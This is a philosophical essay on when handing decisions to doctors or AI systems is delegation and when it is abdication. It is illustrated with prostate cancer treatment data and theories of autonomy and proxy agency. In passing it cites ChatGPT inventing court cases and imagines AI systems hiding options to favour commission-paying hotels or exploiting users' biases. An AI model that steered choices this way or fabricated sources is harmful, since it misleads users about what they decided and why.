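# Delegating decisions to experts and machines: when deference is an exercise of agency and when it is abdication

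## What it means to hand a decision to someone else

Delegating a decision means giving someone else the power to settle a question within some scope. Investors do it when they let a fund manager pick their shares, and parliaments do it when they let a central bank set interest rates. The one who hands the decision over is the principal. The one who receives it, whether a person, a body or a machine, is the delegate. (Lawyers and economists often say "agent" instead, but philosophers use that word for anyone who acts.)

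Philosophers, lawyers, decision theorists and psychologists have all studied delegation, and people can now also delegate to AI systems that will answer almost any question. Much of the research concerns when a person who hands over a decision is still running their own affairs, as a shop owner who hires a manager is, and when they have abdicated. A person abdicates when they stop deciding, either without a good reason or without noticing.

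### One patient, three treatments

Suppose a man of 62 has a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level often rises with prostate cancer. The result is high, and a biopsy finds a cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate. Cancers like this often grow slowly, so he has a choice. He can have his prostate removed, have radiotherapy, or leave the cancer where it is and have regular tests, with treatment in reserve in case it grows. Doctors call this last option active monitoring or, in its more intensive modern form, active surveillance.

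Much of the evidence on that choice comes from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned men to the three options. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) follows its 1,643 participants for a median of 15 years. A companion paper, *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023), covers side effects, based on what the same men said about their bladders, bowels and sex lives between years 7 and 12.

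| Outcome | Monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancer progressed in any way | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Needed pads for urinary leakage, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Had erections sufficient for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
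| Urinated at least twice a night, year 12 | 47% | 34% | 48% |
| Had faecal leakage, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

The differences in death rates are small enough for chance to explain. Early surgery or radiotherapy roughly halved the share of men whose cancer spread, but the extra spread under monitoring had not shown up as extra deaths by year 15, although Hamdy and colleagues had expected it to. General quality-of-life scores were similar in all three groups.

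These figures group men by the treatment they were randomly assigned, but 61% of the monitoring group eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, so the monitoring column includes side effects from those treatments. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments* groups the trial's participants by the treatment they first had and stops counting them once they change, which makes the gap wider. Among men who stayed on monitoring, erectile dysfunction rose from 35% at the start to 53% at six years, compared with 85% after surgery and 74% after radiotherapy. Many of these men had chosen their own treatment, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one, though the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

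All of this is fact, and the patient's urologist knows more about it than he does. She also knows how far the figures apply to him. ProtecT recruited men between 1999 and 2009, without today's MRI scans, and more than a third of them had intermediate or high-risk cancer. For that reason, *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (2026) cautions against applying the results directly to men with confirmed low-risk cancer under modern surveillance. The number of low and intermediate-risk patients on active surveillance has also grown three- to fourfold over 20 years, according to UCSF's *For Early Prostate Cancer ‘Active Surveillance’ Is Now #1 Choice* (2026).

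The urologist cannot look up how much a working bladder is worth to a patient. Compared with surgery, monitoring meant that about five more men in a hundred saw their cancer spread, and about ten fewer needed pads. Two men with the same tumour may weigh those numbers differently without either making a mistake, perhaps because one of them would lie awake over an untreated tumour. Doctors call such a decision preference-sensitive. *Mind the gap* explains that the better option for one patient need not be the better option for another in the same state of health.

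Our patient can decide alone, ask his urologist to decide, or put the case to an AI system. Patients increasingly ask chatbots about prostate cancer. *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026) rates the information from several common chatbots as clear but only moderate in quality, with very little on what to do next. AI has done better on a narrower task. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Code a Decision-Making Aid* (2026) recounts an earlier test in which ChatGPT 4.0's treatment recommendations agreed perfectly with European guidelines. According to *Utilization of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer detection*, developers are also building models to predict how well surgery or radiotherapy would work for an individual patient and what side effects it would have. These tools mostly help with the factual part of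 the choice. A chatbot, like a good urologist, can ask the patient what he cares about, but it has to get the answer from him.

### Advice, deference, delegation and abdication

Everyday speech has the patient "going with what the doctor said" in at least four different situations.

A patient who asks his urologist what she would do may be taking advice. He considers her answer along with his worries about incontinence and his wish to get the matter over with, but he makes the decision himself and keeps the right to ignore her.

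He may be deferring to her in belief, which means adopting her judgement because it is hers, without working the matter out himself. She told him that his chance of dying from this cancer within 15 years is around 3%, and he believes it because she said so. He has not read the trial and could not check its statistics. He still has to decide what to do. Most patients who take advice also defer in this way on some of the facts.

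The patient may be delegating when he says, "You choose, and I'll sign the form." The urologist then decides what to do, within the scope he gave her. She can pick among the three treatments, but he has not told her she may enrol him in a drug trial. He can change his mind until the operation, and others can ask him why he gave her the power to choose.

People can delegate a decision without believing that the delegate is wise. Participants in ProtecT, for example, agreed to let a random draw pick their treatment. They were not deferring to the draw, since it carried no information about their condition, but they did delegate the decision to it. They could still back out, and a fair number did. Of the 1,643 men, 1,260 started with the treatment the draw gave them, and most of the others had a different one.

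He may instead have abdicated. He signs the same form as the man who delegates, and may use the same words. But perhaps he didn't realize he had a choice, or has no reason to trust this urologist except that she is in the room, or couldn't explain to his wife why he left the decision to the urologist. The urologist or the clinic's routine then settles the question, and he has no part in it except to bear the consequences.

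Surveys of patients' preferences capture some of this. Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, pooled four German surveys in which 7,169 men chose among five statements. Only 2.4% simply wanted to make the final selection, and 30.0% wanted to make it after seriously considering the doctor's opinion, which is taking advice. Most (62.2%) wanted to share the responsibility. Another 4.8% wanted the doctor to make the final decision after considering their opinion, and 0.7% wanted to leave all treatment decisions to the doctor. *Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions* gives a similar split for 224 men, of whom 2.7% wanted the physician to decide. But samples can differ widely. Ihrig and colleagues also list a 1995 Canadian study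 in which 58% of 57 patients preferred a passive role.

The five statements don't cover deference in belief, since someone can insist on making the final decision and still take every fact on trust. They also don't distinguish delegation from abdication, because someone who wants to leave everything to the doctor may have thought hard about it or may have given up.

Clinical practice does not match these wishes very well. In *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) recorded urology appointments at four US veterans' hospitals and then checked which treatment each man had. The urologist's recommendation predicted the treatment, but the preference the man had stated beforehand did not. Of the 118 men whose urologist recommended surgery or radiotherapy, 97 (82%) had one or the other, compared with 2 of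 the 37 (5%) whose urologist recommended surveillance. The recommendations were related to the patient's age and the grade of his tumour, but had no detectable relation to his preferences. Urologists discussed the patient's interest in sex in fewer than 15% of appointments, although sexual function is one of the main things at stake.

One reason for caution is that the men stated their preferences before they knew they had cancer, so some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons. Another is that most of the urologists were still in training. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* covers a later study of 250 men, in which the doctor's recommendation was again the only factor associated with active treatment. Yet those patients were satisfied and felt little conflict about the decision. The researchers suggest that the doctors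 may have considered preferences in ways the study could not measure.

The 82% in the veterans' hospitals could include all four kinds of patient. Some may have weighed the recommendation and agreed with it. Others may have accepted what the urologist said about the risks and drawn their own conclusion, asked her to choose, or never noticed an alternative. Their medical records would look the same. To tell them apart, one would have to know who made the decision and what control over it the patient kept.

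### The bootmaker

Everyone has to rely on other people's judgement. A cancer patient cannot run his own clinical trial, and even his urologist relies on a pathologist to grade the tumour. But someone who always did as they were told would not be running their own life, even if the instructions were good. It is hard to say how much deference amounts to abdication.

In *What is Authority* (1870), the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin thought that even the greatest mind could take in only a small part of human knowledge, so people have to divide intellectual work as they divide other work. But he also imagined a society that obeyed a scientific academy out of reverence, without understanding its laws. He thought this would be a society "not of men, but of brutes", even if the laws agreed perfectly with the latest science.

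Bakunin answers with the example of a bootmaker ("cobbler" in a newer English translation). He consults the bootmaker about boots, and the architect or engineer about houses, canals or railways, but he lets none of them impose their authority on him. He asks several, compares what they say, and keeps the right to criticise and verify. He will even follow their directions, but only "to a certain extent and as long as may seem to me necessary". He can do this without humiliation because no one has forced the bootmaker on him, and he has used his own reason to conclude that the bootmaker knows more about boots.

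So deference can have limits, and a person can withdraw it. Boots make this look easier than it often is. Anyone can tell when a boot pinches and buy the next pair elsewhere, but the patient cannot feel whether someone has misread his biopsy, and he cannot undo a prostatectomy. Comparing experts also takes some ability to judge between them, which he may lack. And much of what Bakunin describes is only taking advice, since he still settles the question himself by picking the opinion that seems most accurate to him. Later philosophers disagree about going further than taking advice. Robert Paul Wolff held that obeying an authority is incompatible with autonomy, while Joseph Raz argued that it can be the best way of acting on one's own reasons.

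### What to choose, and whose choice it is

What the patient should choose and whether the choice is his own are separate questions, though they are easily confused. A man might go on surveillance because his brother-in-law bullied him into it, and the decision would not be his own even if surveillance was the right treatment for him. Another might think for months, have surgery against everyone's advice, and regret it for the rest of his life, but he would still have made his own decision.

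The bullied man lacks autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines autonomy as governing oneself, moved by considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside. Theories of autonomy usually require some competence, such as the ability to think rationally and control oneself, and some authenticity, meaning that the values one acts on are in some sense one's own. Autonomy concerns where a person's desires came from, whereas freedom concerns whether anything prevents the person from acting on them.

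Under that definition, a person can be autonomous without making every decision personally. Some philosophers would also require independence from others, so that a person who freely chooses to live under someone else's command would not count as autonomous. Critics object that this limits autonomy to ways of life the theorist approves of.

In a thin sense, every act of deference belongs to the person who defers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that nobody can act without treating their own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even if they judge only that they should follow someone else's advice or command. A patient who says "whatever you think, doctor" has still decided to go along. But this is true of anyone who acts, including addicts and victims of brainwashing, and the entry calls it only the form of self-government. Whether the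 patient is really governing himself must depend on more than his agreement, and seems to depend on how he came to agree and what control he keeps afterwards.

Delegation involves several steps, in a rough order. Handing over a decision is itself a choice, and the person delegating has to make it knowingly. They need some reason to expect a better result than they would get alone. They then let the delegate's judgement replace their own, as far as the handover requires, so it matters whom they pick and how they check the work. When the result comes in, somebody has to answer for it. People may lose something by handing over certain decisions, most likely moral conclusions and the most personal choices.

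## How choosing not to choose can be one's own choice

A patient who tells his urologist to pick a treatment gives up the choice of treatment but still chooses who will make it. In *Second-Order Agency*, Sunstein (2024) distinguishes first-order agency, which is making a choice oneself, from second-order agency, which is deciding whether and when to do so. Making one's own choices can be a great benefit but also a heavy burden, and people who find it a burden may hand the choice to an employer, a doctor, an algorithm or a regulator.

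People can choose not to choose even over something as minor as lunch. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) describes how, for years, he asked a friend, a behavioural economist, where he would like to eat. Sunstein thought this was polite, but one day the friend told him to decide, explaining that he hated choosing where to go. The friend used second-order agency to give up first-order agency over lunch.

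### Ways of avoiding a decision

Delegation is only one way to avoid a decision. In *Second-Order Decisions* (1998), Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit list eight: rules, presumptions, standards, routines, small steps, picking at random, delegation and mental shortcuts. They call the choice among these strategies a second-order decision. People make such decisions because they know they may get things wrong and that getting them right can take a lot of time, money or worry. In their view, a rational person tries to keep the combined burden of deciding and of making mistakes as low as possible. Sunstein later cautions that these burdens can't simply be added up, because boredom, guilt and lost money have no common scale.

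| Strategy | Effort beforehand | Effort at the time | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, such as "no dessert" | High | Low | Many similar decisions are coming, or self-control is weak | The rule fits some cases badly |
| Small, reversible steps | Low | Low | Information is poor and side effects are hard to foresee | A bad situation continues for too long |
| Picking at random | Low | Low | The options seem about equally good | One option was much better |
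| Delegation | Usually low | High, but for the delegate | A trustworthy delegate is available | The delegate errs, or should not have to carry the burden |

People who adopt a rule save effort by accepting some mistakes in advance. A strict speed limit is wrong for a careful driver rushing a friend to hospital, but the alternative is to argue about every journey. A presumption is a softer rule that can be set aside for a good enough reason, so it prevents some of those mistakes but requires more thinking.

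People who don't know enough to make a good rule can take small steps instead. Sunstein cites computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which participants tried to help the inhabitants of a simulated region by drilling wells, vaccinating children or improving the care of cattle. Most eventually caused a calamity because they did not see how one change would affect the rest of the system. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps.

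In Sunstein's terms, a patient who chooses active surveillance for prostate cancer delegates the decision about treatment to his future self, who will have more test results. But he cannot fully reverse the delay, since the cancer may spread in the meantime.

Delegating a decision to another person reduces the total effort only if the delegate finds the decision easier or minds it less, because someone still has to do the thinking. Delegation can also suit the principal but be unfair to the delegate, who, Sunstein points out, may have no real power to refuse. A parent who leaves the other parent to deal with their child's drinking may get a good decision with little trouble to himself, but Sunstein calls this an abdication of responsibility because nobody should have to bear that burden alone.

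### Making people choose

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that requiring people to choose for themselves can be paternalistic, even though many institutions ask for an active choice to avoid imposing one. Some people have decided that they would rather not choose, and an institution that makes them choose because it thinks choosing is good for them overrides that decision. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism. It is mild, and often attractive, if people can opt out and take a default, but it is ordinary coercive paternalism if they cannot.

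A hospital that required all patients to choose their own treatment would override the choice of the few men in the German surveys who wanted to leave everything to their doctor.

The argument depends on the motive, however. If the urologist refuses to pick because she cannot tell how much the patient would mind leaking urine, she is turning down a job she doesn't think she can do well. A delegate is entitled to do that, and it isn't paternalistic. Institutions can also insist on a personal choice for other people's sake, as when a court protects the defendant by forbidding a juror to let her husband decide her verdict.

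Sunstein's argument works only if the wish not to choose is the person's own. If a clinic has frightened a patient into leaving every decision to its surgeon, a nurse who insists that the patient look at the alternatives may give him back some control over his life.

### Three men who leave it to the doctor

Imagine three men with the same diagnosis, who all say to a doctor, "You choose."

Arthur has read about surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, and cannot rank them. He knows he tends to torment himself over decisions once he has made them. His urologist has treated him for ten years and knows what he cares about, so he asks her to pick.

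Bernard's surgeon earns more when he operates. He tells Bernard, falsely, that men who hesitate usually die and that no layman could understand the options. Bernard is grateful and lets the surgeon decide.

Colin has had six weeks of appointments and very little sleep. He says it to make the conversation stop.

People who use AI systems to help them decide can end up like Bernard or Colin. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma in which either the complexity of their decisions overwhelms them, or they lose autonomy to whoever controls how the system frames the options. (Sellers could build such systems to exploit their customers' ignorance and biases, as Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, warns.)

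Arthur's choice to delegate seems to be his own, Bernard's does not, and Colin's is hard to judge. Philosophers of action have offered several accounts of what makes a choice someone's own, and their accounts differ on Bernard and Colin.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is about people's desires about their own desires. (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit warn that they mean something different by "second-order decisions.") An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, the desire that moves him is in a sense not his. A willing addict also takes the drug, but he is content to be moved by the craving. On this view, an act is a person's own if it comes from a desire he wants to act on.

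Arthur's delegation is clearly his own, since he wants to hand over the decision and is glad to be moved by that wish. Whether Colin's is his own depends on how he regards his wish to be finished. If he despises himself for giving up but does it anyway, he resembles the unwilling addict. If he is tired and content to give in to his tiredness, the delegation is his own. If he has no view either way, he has neither made the wish his own nor rejected it.

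But Bernard also passes this test. He wants to leave the choice to his surgeon and is happy to be a man who trusts surgeons, because the surgeon's lies produced both attitudes. Frankfurt was willing to accept results like this, since he thought it does not matter how people came by their desires as long as they identify with them. This is a serious weakness when judging delegations, because manipulators usually aim to get people to hand over control gladly.

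John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), looks instead at how a desire was formed. A desire is a person's own if he did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if he had paid attention to it, provided he can reflect on it rationally and without deceiving himself. If Bernard found out what the surgeon earns and which of the surgeon's claims were false, he would presumably be furious, so his delegation fails Christman's test.

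Alfred Mele also argues, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), that whether values are a person's own depends on how she came to have them. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because over the years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything. Her colleague Beth works less hard, so the dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. The two women may now be psychologically alike, but Beth's new values are not her own, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to shape them. Bernard's case is less extreme. He used his own judgement, but the surgeon lied to him, so Christman's test fits his case better than Mele's.

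History is less help with Colin, because nobody did anything to him and he knows he was tired. Since Christman requires competent reflection, the test must be what Colin would think after a good night's sleep. Neither he nor his doctor can be sure of that during the appointment, but he can usually go home and give his answer the following week.

People make plans and live by them for years. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Michael Bratman argues that some of these plans are policies about what to count as a reason. For example, someone may have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge, however strongly he feels it. Bratman thinks such policies can represent where a person stands, unlike a passing desire, because they give the person's life continuity over time.

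This makes sense of Colin's case. Perhaps he and his wife have long agreed that whichever of them is worn out will let somebody else decide. Then his delegation fits the way he runs his life, even though he was too tired to think about it at the time. But if his policy is never to settle anything important when exhausted, he has broken it. Bernard's case is harder for Bratman, since Bernard may have had a lifelong policy of trusting specialists, which the surgeon took advantage of. One could reply that Bernard's policy was to trust honest specialists, but that reply again relies on the history of the case.

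Bratman's account also has to allow for people who change. A man who has controlled every detail of his business for forty years may one day hand it to his daughter, and this could be the most considered decision of his life. Bratman can say that the man has adopted a new policy, but it may take months before anyone, including the man, can tell whether he has or whether he acted on a passing mood.

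No single account gets all three patients right. Christman's test identifies the problem in Bernard's case, and Bratman's gives the most sensible answers about Colin. In practice, it seems best to use both by asking whether the person would stand by the delegation after learning how it came about, and whether it fits the way he otherwise lives. Frankfurt's endorsement criterion adds less, mainly because endorsement is so easy to manufacture.

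### Does every choice need another behind it?

A critic could object that this only moves the problem back a step. If Arthur's treatment is his own choice because he chose to delegate it, then the choice to delegate must also be his own. Presumably he would have to choose to make that choice, and so on without end, but nobody can make infinitely many choices.

As a point about deliberation, this has a fairly simple answer. Sunstein notes that people often make second-order decisions, or decisions about how to decide, quickly and without weighing every alternative. They would be foolish to do otherwise, since an exhaustive search for the best way to decide would bring back most of the trouble they were trying to avoid. The economist did not study theories of restaurant choice before telling Sunstein to decide. Gilbert Ryle argued similarly in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that if every intelligent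 act required intelligent planning first, nobody could ever begin.

The objection is harder to answer as a point about ownership, which is how Gary Watson pressed it against Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). A desire about a desire is one more desire, so it is not clear why it should be any more the person's own, and adding a third level of desire does not help. Frankfurt later replied that people can commit themselves decisively. Someone who checks a sum could always check it again, but it is not arbitrary to stop when he is sure that the answer is right. But Bernard is also quite sure, and he stops in the wrong place.

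Bratman has a better reply. A policy gets its authority from its role in a person's life over the years, so it doesn't need a further act of endorsement. Christman can say something similar, because his test concerns how a desire arose and what the person would think of its origin. On either view, Arthur does not have to choose to choose to delegate, but his decision does have to be related in the right way to his existing plans and his past.

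This answer raises a problem. If a delegation can be someone's own without an earlier act of choosing, it is less obvious why a habit of following the satnav, which the driver slid into without noticing, shouldn't also count as the driver's own.

### Acting through someone else

Whatever Arthur's reasons for delegating, he has to authorise his delegate to act in his name if other people are to treat what the delegate does as something Arthur did. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig and the legal philosopher Miguel Garcia-Godinez explain how this works, and call such a delegate a proxy. When a man selling his house gives someone a power of attorney to sign for him at the closing, the proxy signs the documents, but the man is still the one who sells the house.

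A proxy's power comes from the principal's authorisation, which Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, distinguishes from permission. If I let my neighbour walk through my garden, I remove a barrier, but walking through it is still entirely her own act. If I authorise her to sell my garden, I transfer to her my ability to change who owns it. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains that a proxy also holds a social role, which works only if the people involved accept it, including the proxy and those she deals with. A spokesperson cannot announce anything for a company unless her audience recognises that she is speaking for it.

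A proxy can act for a principal only within the principal's own rights and the terms the principal set. Nobody can authorise an estate agent to sell someone else's house. Likewise, Garcia-Godinez denies that a man who orders a killing has killed "by proxy" in the strict sense, because the man had no right to kill that he could pass on. Within his own rights, the principal can make the proxy's power as broad or as narrow as he likes, and parts of it may be implicit. Garcia-Godinez thinks that a proxy may appoint further proxies unless the explicit or implicit terms rule it out. The common law has traditionally started from the opposite maxim, that a delegate may not delegate.

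An act within the limits belongs to the principal because he did part of it. On Garcia-Godinez's analysis, which builds on Ludwig's, selling a house through a proxy is one action made of two events, the owner's authorisation and the proxy's execution, and there is no sale without both. By contrast, a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's money acts in the child's name, but the child never authorised her, and Ludwig points out that we don't say the child buys and sells the assets.

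The principal does not have to intend everything the proxy does. In Ludwig's example, a man lets a proxy invest his money as she thinks best. He is intentionally handling his investments through her, but he does not intentionally buy the shares she picks, and may not know about them. Likewise, if Arthur's urologist picks radiotherapy, he has intentionally left his treatment to her judgement but has not intentionally chosen radiotherapy.

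It would be natural to conclude that the author of an act must take the blame for it, but Garcia-Godinez keeps blame and compensation apart from each other, and only compensation follows authorship. If an owner and his estate agent both know that a house has a defect and sell it without telling the buyer, both are to blame, since both knowingly took part. Either could escape blame with a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not his fault. For compensation, what normally matters is whether the proxy stayed within her power. A company pays for the harm that an authorised announcement causes. If the spokesperson ignored her instructions, the announcement is hers and she owes the compensation, although the company may also be liable for failing to supervise her. So an owner can be the author of a sale, and have to pay for the damage, without having done anything wrong. (Some legal duties cannot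 be passed on at all.)

A person can also give authorisation without owning the decision to give it, in Frankfurt's, Christman's or Bratman's sense. Colin may sign a valid form when the decision to sign was hardly his. Courts can set aside agreements that people made because of fraud or duress, which might help Bernard, but they rarely do so because somebody was tired.

### Can an AI system be a proxy?

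Garcia-Godinez holds that proxies are autonomous agents and "not mere instruments". They can act intentionally, accept a role and answer for what they do in it. A dog cannot be its owner's proxy, even though the owner has to pay for what it breaks. In his example of an AI technology that breaks data protection rules, the proxy is the IT company that a state or corporation hired to install it.

American law points to the same conclusion. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the Restatement of Agency, an authoritative summary of the common law, which defines agency as a relationship in which one person assents to another person acting on his behalf and under his control, and the other consents to do so. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) notes that the Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

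Wu discusses a recent case in which it mattered whether a purchase was the act of the user or of the AI company. Perplexity offers an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon objected. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop. The court treated Perplexity itself as a visitor to Amazon's computers, so the users' permission was not enough. In August an appeals court lifted the order, reasoning that it is the user who visits Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant". The appeals court relied on the assistant's running in a browser on the user's own machine, and it left open what would happen if the provider had more control. Wu thinks that the software's location is a poor test and that courts should ask on whose behalf it was acting.

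Calling these systems instruments is still a little awkward. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI system to make a million dollars on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. This raises the questions of whether there are websites the system should not use, even though the user never mentioned them, when it should check with him, and whether it may pass some of the work to other AI systems. Nobody needs to ask such questions about a hammer, but Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez ask them about the limits of a proxy's power.

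A user can therefore carry out the principal's half of authorisation with a machine by setting its task and limits and keeping the ability to stop it. But the machine cannot carry out the proxy's half, which is to take on duties and be held to them. It can produce the words "I accept", and philosophers may argue about whether it has intentions, but it cannot pay compensation or lose its licence. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that the threat of liability does not deter an AI system, and that the system lacks the single clear principal that agency law presupposes, because its trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape its behaviour.

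When a human proxy exceeds her authority, the act becomes hers instead of the principal's. An AI system cannot take over an act in this way, so when it goes beyond its instructions, the act must belong to the user or to one of the companies behind the system. Wu argues that only the provider, not the code, can hold or exceed delegated authority. For now it seems most accurate to call such a system an instrument, though one with far more discretion than earlier instruments had.

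### Tied to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to free him. In a Ulysses contract, someone likewise authorises other people to overrule his later wishes. Some people with bipolar disorder write one when they are well, asking their doctors to admit them to hospital during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time.

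Contracts like this are stricter than the usual ways of guarding against temptation. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention people who adopt a rule because they know they will give in if there are cigarettes or chocolates in the house. These people can still drop the rule and go to the shop, but Ulysses made sure he could not reverse his decision.

There are good reasons to want every delegation to be revocable. The Restatement defines an agent as subject to the principal's control, and Sunstein observes that the person who delegates usually keeps the power to end the arrangement. That power helps to distinguish delegating a decision from giving it away. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered the extreme case of a man who sells himself into slavery. The man uses his freedom to give it up permanently, and Mill did not think a principle of freedom could require anyone to enforce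 such a sale.

If the crew had untied Ulysses when he begged them to, they would have defeated the plan he had asked them to carry out. On Bratman's view, the ropes protect his standing plans from a desire that will pass within the hour. Christman's test also supports keeping him tied, since Ulysses would reject the process by which the song gave him that desire. Frankfurt's view supports it too, as long as Ulysses still wants not to act on the desire while he strains at the ropes. That view is less helpful for a manic patient whose higher-order desires have also changed and who is delighted with the person he has become.

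Binding someone who will simply change his mind is harder to justify. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away, revocable only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he asks. Nobody has drugged or bewitched him, and his new views may have grown out of twenty years of experience. If his wife refuses, she keeps her promise to the young man, but it is much less clear that she is respecting the autonomy of the middle-aged man he has become.

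The difference between these cases suggests that a delegation can remain one's own even if it cannot be revoked at every moment. Ulysses gave up control over one matter for a short time, and he had good grounds for expecting his judgement to be worse during that time, not just different. The Russian also bound himself on one matter, but not for a short time, and he had no such grounds. Ordinary surgery is closer to Ulysses's case, because a patient under anaesthetic cannot withdraw his consent either, and nobody thinks he has abdicated.

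A person may also have the right to revoke a delegation but be unable to use it. Kolt quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is over. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The user may be entitled to call the machine off at any time, but in practice he is bound by his original instruction, perhaps without having meant to be.

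## Knowing that one has delegated

A driver who has followed her satnav to work for two years may never have decided to let it choose the route. At first she compared its suggestions with the route she knew. She gradually stopped comparing, and now she follows the arrow while thinking about something else. If a passenger asked why she goes past the hospital, she might say it's quicker, or she might realise she doesn't know.

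A person who delegates knowingly is aware that someone or something else is settling a question, who or what that is, and how much of the question it is settling. People often know only part of this.

When a urologist has decided on surgery before the appointment and mentions the alternatives only in passing, the patient may believe that he made the decision himself.

The New York lawyer Steven Schwartz knew that he had delegated work to ChatGPT, but he misunderstood what it was. In Mata v. Avianca in 2023, he relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He told the judge that he had thought it was a kind of search engine and had not realised it could invent cases.

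It is even easier to misjudge how much one has delegated. Suppose a traveller asks an AI system for three hotels in Lisbon and picks the one with a balcony. She chose from only three of several hundred hotels. If the system had left out every hotel that doesn't pay commission, it would have made more of the decision than she did, and she would probably still say she picked the hotel herself.

### What people lose by not knowing

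A person can't change an arrangement she doesn't know about. A driver can't take back the choice of route if she has forgotten the satnav is making it. If she is wrong about who is choosing, she may change the wrong thing, as when a patient switches urologists to escape a policy that the whole hospital follows.

A person also needs to know where an answer came from to judge how confident to be in it. Suppose a woman works out the answer to a yes-or-no question and then asks a chatbot, which agrees with her. Each of them is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. So when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64/68). But if she got her answer from the same chatbot last week and has forgotten, she has only asked it twice. The second answer adds almost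 no evidence, so she should stay at about 80%.

Finally, someone who is mistaken about who made a decision can't properly answer for it. If the patient's wife asks why he is having surgery, the reasons he gives won't be the ones that produced the decision, so she can't find the weak point in the actual reasoning. If the operation goes badly, he may blame himself for a choice that was really the urologist's, and nobody will think to question the urologist.

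Joseph Raz holds the related view that governments and other authorities can be legitimate only if people can know that they are legitimate.

### Trust that nobody notices

It would be unreasonable to require people to keep all this in mind whenever they rely on something, because they rely on things constantly. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that one important kind of trust consists in not questioning what we rely on. He thinks that we can trust a climbing rope, a phone calendar or the ground as well as people. Most philosophers have thought that we can trust only people or groups, because trust involves counting on someone's goodwill or commitments.

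On his account, a climber who trusts her rope is disposed to accept straight away that it will hold and to turn aside questions about whether it will. Evidence can overcome both dispositions, but it has to be stronger than evidence that would merely count against the rope in an open-minded inspection. Similarly, someone who trusts a friend's knowledge of films will usually keep trusting it after catching the friend in one mistake.

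A beginner may have read that modern climbing ropes hardly ever break and still worry about hers halfway up the wall. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers jump off repeatedly, from slightly higher each time, until falling bores them. After that they can stop thinking about the rope and concentrate on the climb. The trained climber thinks about her rope less than the beginner but has no less control over what she is doing.

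Nguyen and his spouse keep a shopping list in a shared Google document, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it. He doesn't try to remember which of them added each item. He treats the list much as he treats his own memory, although he points out that this also gives Google the power to change what he buys by adding or deleting items.

These cases suggest that people don't need to be aware of each decision as long as they understand the arrangement. Nguyen knows that he and his spouse share a list, that Google stores it, and that it covers the groceries. The driver, by contrast, drifted into her arrangement and may never have thought about what it covers.

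Some unnoticed trust is not delegation. After a head-on collision, Nguyen could no longer drive without worrying about the other cars. He realised only then how much he had been trusting other drivers, although his opinion of their goodwill had not changed. But he had not abdicated anything before the crash, because how other people drove was never his decision. The same is true of his toddler, who eats whatever he is given, but not of the driver, whose route was hers to choose.

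Nguyen thinks unquestioning trust makes people both efficient and vulnerable, because it works by removing checks. People also can't trace everything they depend on. A doctor relies on a journal article, whose authors relied on statisticians and on the makers of their instruments, and so on. Nguyen says he has very little idea "who or what" he is outsourcing to when he lets Google Search direct his attention, and the company can change how the search works without users noticing.

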